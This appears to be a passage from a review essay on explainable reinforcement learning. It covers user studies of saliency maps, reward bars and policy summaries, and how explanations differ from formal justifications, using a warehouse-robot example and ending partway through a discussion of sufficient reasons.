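Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, such as a danger nobody thought to list. The most direct test is therefore whether an explanation helps real users find what is missing. Tests where people do simplified tasks cost less and suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow in a hurry. Tests without people make most sense once experiments have shown that what a program measures matters to people.

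Most research on explainable reinforcement learning evaluates explanations without testing them on people, and often lacks that earlier evidence. Only about a quarter of the works that Saulières surveyed include a user study. The share may be even lower in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers report a test on people, although it relies on a keyword search, which would miss studies described in other words.

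*XRL-Bench* (2024), the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, measures fidelity and stability instead of asking people to judge explanations, because people tend to favour simple ones and relying too much on their judgement could reward persuasiveness. That is a good reason to measure fidelity alongside studies with people, but a fidelity score doesn't measure whether anyone understood the explanation.

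Most of the studies that involve people use simplified tasks, including the studies of action influence models (120 people), distal explanations (90) and policy summaries (147).

### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was a computer science major or had taken a course in AI. The researchers built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four quarters of the map each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its allies take damage.

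One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing what it did and their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

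People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

People who saw reward bars may have earned some of their marks easily, because the researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score and gave marks for writing that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars.

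The reward bars also revealed a fault that participants could not have copied from the instructions. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, although after training it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other choice. This happened because the agent learned with SARSA, so its estimates still accounted for random exploratory moves that had sometimes hit allies during training. Eight people noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. This is good evidence that the bars can reveal such a fault, but about seven in eight of the people who saw them did not mention it.

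The corresponding evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants had seen maps, so chance alone would produce 10 or more out of 15 about 15% of the time.

### More information, worse predictions

The same participants' predictions did not clearly benefit from the explanations. Their accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next and did not improve over the session, and no group was the most accurate throughout.

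At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted the agent's choice correctly, so explanations could add little. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing among the four quarters. Nobody who saw only reward bars predicted the first of these two correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that those people needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

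Reward bars may have helped at a decision where the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank threatening an ally. Most participants (77%) got it wrong, but about two-thirds of those who got it right had seen the bars.

At three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a member of the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both explanations chose the wrong target after trying to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier enemies.

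The timings also suggest that people given both explanations had too much to take in. At every decision, the extra time they took over the control group was more than the extra time for maps alone and bars alone added together. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### When contrastive explanations help

An explanation can be shorter if it describes only how the agent differs from something people already know. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with decision trees that described how a character moved through a maze. A complete tree gave an action for every position. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the character differed from another player, Alice, and was marked "same as Alice" everywhere else. Participants had memorised Alice's policy,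 which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who could not pass the practice questions in two attempts. The others predicted eight moves each, with the tree in front of them. Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and large ones had 9 or 10:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
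|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Neither | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | Neither | Neither | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | Neither | 90% | 80% |

The contrastive tree did not do significantly better on any measure, even when it was half the size, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people found it tiring to keep Alice's policy in mind, though 98% could recall it halfway through.

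Contrastive explanations might do better in practice. Participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier, whereas a doctor comparing an agent's advice with her own habits would not have to memorise anything. The researchers also expect contrastive trees to help more than complete trees when the complete tree would be too large to follow.

The result provides little evidence about Madumal's "why not?" answers, which compare the reasons for two actions in one state. In the maze, the tree showed what the character would do but not why. The researchers also generated the policies at random rather than having an agent learn them. They checked that each tree matched its policy in at least 99% of sampled positions, so the study tested how easily people can use an accurate description.

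### Reward bars with policy summaries

Reward bars might also work well with policy summaries. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the combination on 127 people with a driving game and 159 with Pac-Man.

The researchers trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Some saw video clips of these moments, and the others saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of rewards, participants then said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

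Reward bars led to significantly more correct answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, although it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the agent that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes, the success rates were 55% with both, 44% with bars and random clips, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random clips alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The uncertainty around the four measured rates is large.

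Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars. Participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars show a value for each reward. In Pac-Man, the researchers decided on the correct answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, so the test partly measured whether participants read the bars as the researchers did.

The agents had also learned with HRA, so the bars could show predicted rewards that an agent would never collect together. Asking what the agent would go on to collect might reveal this error, but asking about its priorities would not.

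Participants with reward bars answered more questions correctly than people who watched clips, but were no more confident or satisfied.

### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings are not enough to show that an explanation works. They want studies to measure whether an explanation changes what people do, and they call such measures objective. *XRL-Bench* uses the word differently, for tests that involve no people.

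For people who are debugging an agent or working alongside it, they propose these measures:

| What to measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | May be easy to guess, and says little about long-term plans |
| Identifying the agent's overall goal | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Predicting the next subgoal | Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
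| Saying what change to the state would change the action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Score of a team of people and agents | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflicts between team members, such as blocking each other | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Varies a lot for unrelated reasons |

The explanation in a prediction test also must not contain the answer. If participants have to predict the robot's next action, for example, the explanation can't say that the robot is about to dock. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the next action, to show how much people can work out unaided. They would keep ratings as a supplement, since a user who is confidently wrong may be worse off than one who got no explanation.

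The goal test soon had a trial. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25%:

| Explanation | Correct | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
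|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence about the next action is close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend, and the saliency map did no better than that sentence. This is unsurprising, since a map that highlights a ghost fits an agent that is fleeing the ghost, hunting it or trying to die. The chart of expected rewards did much better for the agent that was trying to lose a life (50.5%) than for the others, because only its expected rewards were negative and people could identify it from the sign alone.

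Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

The best-performing explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour, which gives no reasons. The result shows that watching an agent is a good way to learn its goal. It doesn't show that the other explanations described the agent wrongly, and several participants said they found the explanations or the task confusing.

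### Doctors and treatment decisions

Few studies come close to a real task, but Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They tested the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients described on a computer. Doshi-Velez and Kim would still count this as application-grounded, their top level of evaluation, because that level includes experts working on a simplified version of their own task.

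Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the AI's doses, and some with the AI's doses and a feature attribution explaining them. Compared with no advice, the AI's doses alone shifted the fluid dose doctors prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the AI's doses with the explanation shifted it by 85. The shift for the other drug was the same with or without the explanation.

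Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Some said that the features the AI relied on did not seem medically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues note that the advice alone may already have persuaded all the doctors it could. They also point out that feature importance is a basic kind of explanation, so a forecast of each dose's outcome might have had more effect.

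Nobody knows the best dose for many of these patients, so the study could measure whether doctors followed the advice but not whether they should have. More influence on the doctors would therefore not necessarily have been better.

A more recent experiment did measure the quality of decisions, though it compared types of advice and its summary does not describe the AI as a reinforcement learning system. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Always following its recommendations would have selected the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw those recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for physicians who got less prescriptive advice.

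Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendations helped because they prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, even wrong advice can improve a joint decision without teaching the person anything about how the AI works.

### Why one kind of success does not guarantee another

These studies measure different things, and a good result on each can come about without a good understanding of the agent:

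| Measure | What people do | How they can do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | The explanation sounds plausible |
| Description | Say how the agent works | They repeat terms from the interface |
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do | A simple rule happens to match its behaviour |
| Trust | Say whether they would rely on it | The agent seems competent |
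| Joint decisions | Complete a task with its help | The advice makes them think again |

People's ratings of an explanation do not always match how well they perform with it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that new explanations improved both people's answers and their ratings in a simulated search-and-rescue task with several agents. But in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people using a self-driving car simulator rated plain-language explanations as significantly more useful, yet performed significantly better with decision trees.

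A study that collects only preferences would miss a conflict like that. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), for example, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations and asked which helped them more to understand the agent. People preferred explanations with plenty of information. It would be risky to assume that such explanations also lead to better predictions, because the people with the most information had trouble in Anderson and colleagues' game.

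Trust is the hardest result to interpret, because more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Eight strategy-game experts tried Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs and gave them average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but they did not rate an alternative, and the study did not include a faulty agent. A better test would give people a good agent and a bad one, and check whether the explanation raises trust in the good agent and lowers it in the bad one.

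These measures also don't establish that an explanation is faithful to the agent, because they test people rather than comparing the explanation with the agent. People who learned the false rule that the warehouse robot docks after three hours of work could predict its docking just as well, and be just as satisfied, as people who learned the real rule about its battery, unless the study included a robot with a bigger battery.

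In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) give people a surrogate for the agent, such as a decision tree, and ask them to work out the agent's action from it by hand. This shows whether people can read the tree, but someone who reads it correctly can still be wrong about the agent wherever the tree and the agent differ.

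## What separates a statistical explanation from a formal justification?

People may take an accurate explanation as evidence for a claim it does not support. When the warehouse robot drives to the dock, its manager might want to know what made it go there, what will probably happen next, whether it always docks in such states, or whether it is breaking a rule, and each answer needs different evidence.

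A statistical explanation explains a decision using estimates fitted to samples of behaviour or training data. A formal justification is a proof that a stated claim about a decision follows from an explicit policy, model and specification in every case covered. The contrast draws on philosophy, law, statistics and computer science, which don't all use these words the same way.

### Four claims about one decision

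Suppose the manager bans robots from the dock during safety inspections. Here are four claims someone might make about a trip to the dock:

- Cause: a low battery reading made the robot choose the dock.
- Forecast: docking will probably lead to a large delivery.
- Proof: the robot provably docks in every state where the reading is below 20%.
- Norm: the robot is keeping the manager's rule.

Any one of them can be true while the other three are false:

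| What happens | The only true claim |
|---|---|
| A low reading sends the robot to the dock, but with medicine on board it would have delivered that first. The dock is usually occupied, and an inspection is under way. | Cause |
| The robot docks after every three hours of work and at no other time. The dock is usually free, but an inspection is under way. | Forecast |
| The robot docks in every state, whatever its battery reading. The dock is usually occupied, and an inspection is under way. | Proof |
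| The robot docks after every three hours of work and at no other time. The dock is usually occupied, but there is no inspection. | Norm |

A proof that an agent behaves in a certain way need not explain why it does. For example, if a robot always docks, it is easy to prove that it docks whenever its battery is low, even though the battery level has no effect on its behavior.

Philosophers have long separated causes from norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes motivating reasons, which guide a person's action, from normative reasons, which a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favouring the action. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and motivation* (1997), someone jumps into a canal because of a belief but has no normative reason to jump. If the canal was frozen and the person didn't notice, there was even a reason not to jump, though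 it played no part in the decision. Similarly, the faulty estimates of Yau and colleagues' weaker blackjack agent correctly explain why it stopped drawing cards, but they don't make stopping a good choice.

Writers on AI usually reserve "justification" for the claim about norms. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces this usage back to XPLAIN, a 1983 program that justified its recommendations with background knowledge. It also warns that a justification can deceive. Telling users that the country's best physicians helped to build a system may win their trust without giving them any reason for its recommendation. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe the process that produced it.

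Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, make the same distinction, using a loan application as an example. The applicant's risk score starts at 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8. This is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. These Shapley scores explain how the model reached 0.8. The applicant could accept every number and still ask why two defaults should outweigh a stable job. To answer, the bank would have to give a reason for its policy.

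A formal justification doesn't supply such a reason either. It can show that a decision meets a norm only after someone has written the norm down exactly. If the manager forgot to ban docking during fire drills, a robot could provably follow the written rule and still block the firefighters. A proof also assumes its model is correct. An engineer can prove that docking is worth 2.6 if the dock is free four times in five, but that premise is a statistical estimate that comes from counting. The conclusion that docking is worth 2.6 is therefore no more certain than the estimate.

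### What the three main methods claim

The action influence model, the minimal sufficient explanation and the policy summary can all produce a short, plausible account of an agent, but they make different claims:

| | Action influence model | Minimal sufficient explanation | Policy summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it claim? | This action leads towards a goal | The reasons for one action outweigh those against it | The agent acted like this |
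| About what? | The environment | The agent's learned Q-values | The agent's behaviour |
| Over which cases? | States like those in the training records | Two actions in one state | The states shown |
| On what evidence? | Regressions on a graph drawn by a person | The Q-values and some addition | Recordings |
| What would refute it? | Changing a supposed cause and seeing no effect | A mistake in the addition | A faulty recording |

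Madumal's equations are regressions, so a good fit does not establish that the arrows in the causal graph are causal. The numbers of workers and supply depots could both rise during a game without either affecting the other. The causal claim comes from the person who drew the arrow. To test it, an experimenter would have to change the number of workers and hold everything else fixed. The decision tree that Madumal and colleagues added in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* models the agent's choices. A single state where the agent and the tree pick different actions shows that the tree does not match the policy exactly.

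A minimal sufficient explanation comes closer to a proof. Juozapaitis and colleagues want it to be a "valid certificate for the preference ordering" of two actions. For the warehouse robot, the value expected from the large parcel is the certificate for preferring docking, because it outweighs all the disadvantages. The explanation can omit any further advantages, because they could only widen the gap.

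But the certificate covers only the robot's learned estimates. If the dock has become much busier since training, carrying the small parcel may be the better choice. The robot's estimates have not changed, so the certificate is still valid and the robot still goes to the dock. So the same explanation is a formal justification of a claim about the robot's estimates and a statistical explanation of what will happen in the warehouse. Juozapaitis and colleagues could check the learned values in CliffWorld, but most engineers have no exact model of their agent's environment.

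A viewer of a policy summary may draw wrong conclusions about the states it omits. Suppose the manager watches the robot in 300 randomly chosen states and never sees it break a rule. If the robot broke a rule in 1% of states, the manager would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no violations. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%, but a rate below 1% could still mean thousands of violations in a million states. This calculation does not apply to HIGHLIGHTS summaries, because HIGHLIGHTS does not choose states at random.

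### Three ways to hold a system to account

Doshi-Velez has also studied when the law should demand explanations. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compares explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms people can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. It should show at least one of three things: which factors mattered most, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases had different outcomes. None of these requires access to a program's inner workings. An investigator can test whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the applicant's race and running the program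 again.

This also makes it possible to measure how faithful an explanation is. If the explanation is a simple rule that predicts the program's output, an investigator can make small changes to the input and count how often the rule predicts the output correctly. But the investigator must know which factors to test. A program that never receives a person's gender may infer it from their shopping habits, and nobody can check for that without data on gender.

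Statistical evidence concerns a system's overall record. A lower accident rate can justify using an automatic landing system even if nobody can explain each landing, and some kinds of discrimination show up only in totals. Statistical evidence cannot settle who was to blame for a particular crash. It works best when people can define a bad outcome exactly and can accept waiting for some to happen. It suits strict liability, the legal rule that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of why they designed it that way.

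People trust encryption because of proofs, and a lottery can be fair because it follows a fixed procedure, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular number came up. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call such theoretical guarantees the gold standard when people can completely formalise both the problem and the solution, but say that most situations do not allow this. They recommend explanation when the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

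That division of labour is sensible, but the three tools can also work in sequence. Suppose the warehouse robot often blocks an aisle, and nobody has written a rule about aisles. Engineers then have no rule to prove anything about, and the delivery figures may look fine. An explanation could show that the robot waits there because the aisle is close to the dock. Engineers could then write the missing rule and try to prove that a new policy follows it.

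Doshi-Velez and colleagues go too far when they call guarantees "a form of perfect accountability". A proof shows that a system follows its specification, but someone still has to be accountable for the specification.

### Finding the records that matter

Statistical evidence can depend on very few observations. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020), by Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues including Doshi-Velez, presents a way to find them. Doctors cannot simply try out a new treatment policy on patients, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from records of patients who had other treatments.

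One method, fitted Q-evaluation, goes through the recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward $r$ and the next state $x'$. For each transition, it calculates a target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{q}\bigl(x', \pi_e(x')\bigr)$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\hat{q}$ is the current estimate of its Q-values. It fits new estimates to these targets and repeats the process. In the experiments, the estimate for a state and action was an average over similar cases in the records.

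The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the policy's estimated value $\hat{v}$ when someone removes that transition from the data. Dividing by the original estimate gives its relative size:

$$I_j = \hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}, \qquad \tilde{I}_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat{v}|}$$

Suppose the warehouse has records of five trips to the dock, which was free on four of them. The estimated value of docking is 2.6. Without the one trip to an occupied dock, the estimate would be 3.5, so that trip has an influence of 35%. With 500 trips in the same proportions, removing one trip to an occupied dock would change the estimate by about 0.3%.

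Refitting the estimates to measure each transition's influence would take too long in a large dataset, so Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that give the exact influence without refitting. If no transition has an influence above a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the estimate appears stable. If some do, an expert checks whether they are typical. If an influential transition leads to a state where the records contain no action similar to the one the policy would take next, the data cannot support an estimate.

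They tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the true value. With plenty of data, the program flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With less data, it found a dead end of the kind just described, and the estimate was off by 38%. In two further cases, the program flagged transitions for an expert to check. The flagged transitions were typical in one case, where the estimate was off by 8%, and extreme outliers in the other, where it was off by 23%.

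The team then used records of intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever treatment was most common in the 50 most similar recorded states. The program flagged six of the 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. In one, which had an influence of 29%, the patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, yet nobody gave any treatment. An intensive care doctor noticed that the patient was alert and had normal readings before and after, and concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, the doctor decided that the recorded time of a treatment was wrong. After the researchers corrected these two records, the program no longer flagged either transition.

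This kind of explanation is useful, but it describes the evidence for an estimate, not the reason for any one treatment. A clean result also doesn't prove that the estimate is right. If a hospital's system recorded every treatment an hour late, the estimate could be wrong even though removing any single record would change it very little. Mathematical error bounds exist for such estimates, but Gottesman and colleagues say that they are often too wide to be useful or rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One such assumption is that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

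### Explanations that carry no information

Even when an explanation of one decision is accurate, the user may learn nothing from it about how the model treats any other input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove this for several popular methods in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

Suppose a user knows that a decision function $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all differentiable functions, and has seen its output for an input $x_0$. The functions that $f$ could still be are

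$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

The user then receives an explanation $E(f, x_0)$, which narrows the possibilities to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

It is not enough for the explanation to rule out a few odd functions if those that remain could still do almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible each set is, using its Rademacher complexity:

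$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by tossing a coin. A set has high complexity if it usually contains a function that matches the random labels well. The explanation is informative if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

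An "explanation" that merely repeats the output $f(x_0)$ fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful.

The argument is simplest for gradients. A differentiable function that fits the random labels as well as possible can be changed only within a small region around $x_0$ that contains none of the labelled inputs, so that its gradient at $x_0$ agrees with the explanation. The new function is still differentiable and fits the labels equally well, so the explanation has not reduced the complexity.

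This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients provably work for small enough changes, because a user cannot know how small is small enough without further information. Suppose the robot's score for docking falls by 0.1 for each extra percentage point of charge when the battery is at 15%. The score could still start rising at 15.1%. If the developer guarantees that this slope changes by no more than 0.01 per percentage point, the gradient becomes informative, because the score must then keep falling until the charge reaches at least 25%.

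The other methods follow a similar pattern. In the table, an anchor has two parts. One is a rule, such as "battery below 20%", and the other is the share of inputs satisfying that rule that lead to the same decision. A counterfactual here does not have to be close to the original input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limits on the gradient and how fast it changes |
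| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

An anchor with no exceptions is informative because it fixes the decision throughout a region, much like a sufficient reason. The closest counterfactual also describes a region, since every nearer input must lead to the original decision. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the closest. A developer can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that it is locally stable, meaning it changes by only a limited amount within a stated distance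 of $x_0$. The proof assumes an overall limit on how steep the function can be.

These results hold even with perfect calculation and an honest developer. They apply to functions of numerical inputs, which include networks that compute Q-values. They do not show that explanations of real networks are false. A real network may well be smooth enough for a gradient to be useful, but a user cannot rely on this unless someone establishes it. The test also requires little, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues still find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind would be adequate for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act.

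They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to give the rationale for one decision. They reply that these methods find that rationale by testing the model on other inputs, so it is fair to ask what the result shows about the model's behaviour on those inputs. This is a good answer for SHAP and anchors, but a weaker one for reward bars, which come from values the agent adds up in the present state. The bars show which estimates settled this choice, but they may show nothing about other states.

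### What it takes to overturn a decision

A person who wants to challenge a decision has to show that this particular decision is wrong. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and explanations are supposed to help them use it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations give people very weak grounds for contesting a decision.

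Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay, and approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true details put the probability above the threshold.

Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. Even if common sense is right, the model's estimate must be wrong only for some similar application, and it may still be correct for this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals and anchors, which can at best show that the model makes a wrong decision for some similar application. Most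 models make such mistakes, so finding one is rarely enough to overturn a refusal.

They recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is an incorrect input whose correction would change the decision, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The doctor's correction of the blood pressure reading was similar, though it concerned an estimate of a policy's value. Another is relevant information missing from the model's inputs. For example, a student accused of cheating could produce dated drafts of the essay.

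The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank's training process could have produced 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, because 30 of the models are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is. This is a good reason to review the case, but it does not establish which answer is right.

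The argument from disagreement does not always apply to agents, because two actions can be equally good, whereas a loan has one correct decision under these definitions. If half of a set of trained robots deliver parcel A first and half deliver parcel B first, and the parcels are worth the same, none of the robots has made a mistake.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly conclude that counterfactuals are a poor way to detect errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own altered inputs on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have this kind of access.

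A further weakness of explanations made with a surrogate is that someone who challenges one is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. Leonelli (2026) makes this point about language models in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, but it applies equally to a tree that imitates an agent.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. The warehouse robot's records would therefore need to include the battery reading, the policy version, the rules in force at the time and who set them. According to Tajouri and colleagues, neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act explicitly requires a justification. Berlin's data protection authority is the first to require one for automated decisions, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026).

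### Do users need proofs?

Most people who ask for a reason do not want a proof, and many could not use one. Huang and Grote note that people need training to read statistical explanations correctly, whereas children learn to reason about how things might have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. They propose a division of labour in which experts establish that a model is reliable and the public is assured that they have done so. The evidence is the model's track record, so nobody needs to understand how the model works.

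Explanations also take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals expect these explanations from new doctors but not from experienced ones. They suggest that regulators could similarly require faithful explanations from an AI system only some of the time or in certain contexts. Requiring an explanation for everything might force developers to reject a more accurate system.

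*Justifiability and AI* reports the usual complaint about approximate reasons, that they merely rationalise a decision after the fact. This is a serious fault if someone offers the reason as evidence that the decision was proper. It matters less if the reason helps a person work with the agent and the person knows how often it fails. "It docks when its battery is low" is good enough for a warehouse worker who wants to stay out of the robot's way, even if it is wrong one time in thirty. But a technician about to put a hand inside the dock during an inspection needs to know that the robot will not come at all.

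## Can the reasons for an action be proved?

The technician at the dock needs a claim that holds in every case the robot could meet. For a single decision, the simplest claim of this kind is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if dropping any of its inputs would leave the decision open. (It is different from the minimal sufficient explanation in reward decomposition, which compares two actions.)

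If $N$ is the policy, $v$ the current input and $E$ a set of inputs, then $E$ is a sufficient reason when

$$\forall x:\; \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in E\bigr) \rightarrow N(x) = N(v)$$

Take a car that brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and either the car is going fast or the road is wet. All three conditions hold, so the car brakes. There are two minimal sufficient reasons: the obstacle together with the speed, and the obstacle together with the wet road. The obstacle isn't enough by itself, because the car would not brake for it at low speed on a dry road. Speed and a wet road aren't enough either, because the car never brakes without an obstacle.

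### Scores and sets

Shapley values describe the same decision differently. If all eight combinations of the three conditions are equally likely, the car brakes in three of them, so learning that all three conditions hold raises the probability of braking from 0.375 to 1. The Shapley values divide up this rise. Here they are next to those for a second car, which brakes if there is an obstacle or if it is going fast on a wet road:

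| Car brakes if | Minimal sufficient reasons | Obstacle | Fast | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, and fast or wet | Obstacle with fast; obstacle with wet | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Obstacle, or fast and wet | Obstacle alone; fast with wet | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The ranking and the scores for speed and wet road are the same for both cars. But speed and a wet road together are enough to make the second car brake and not the first.

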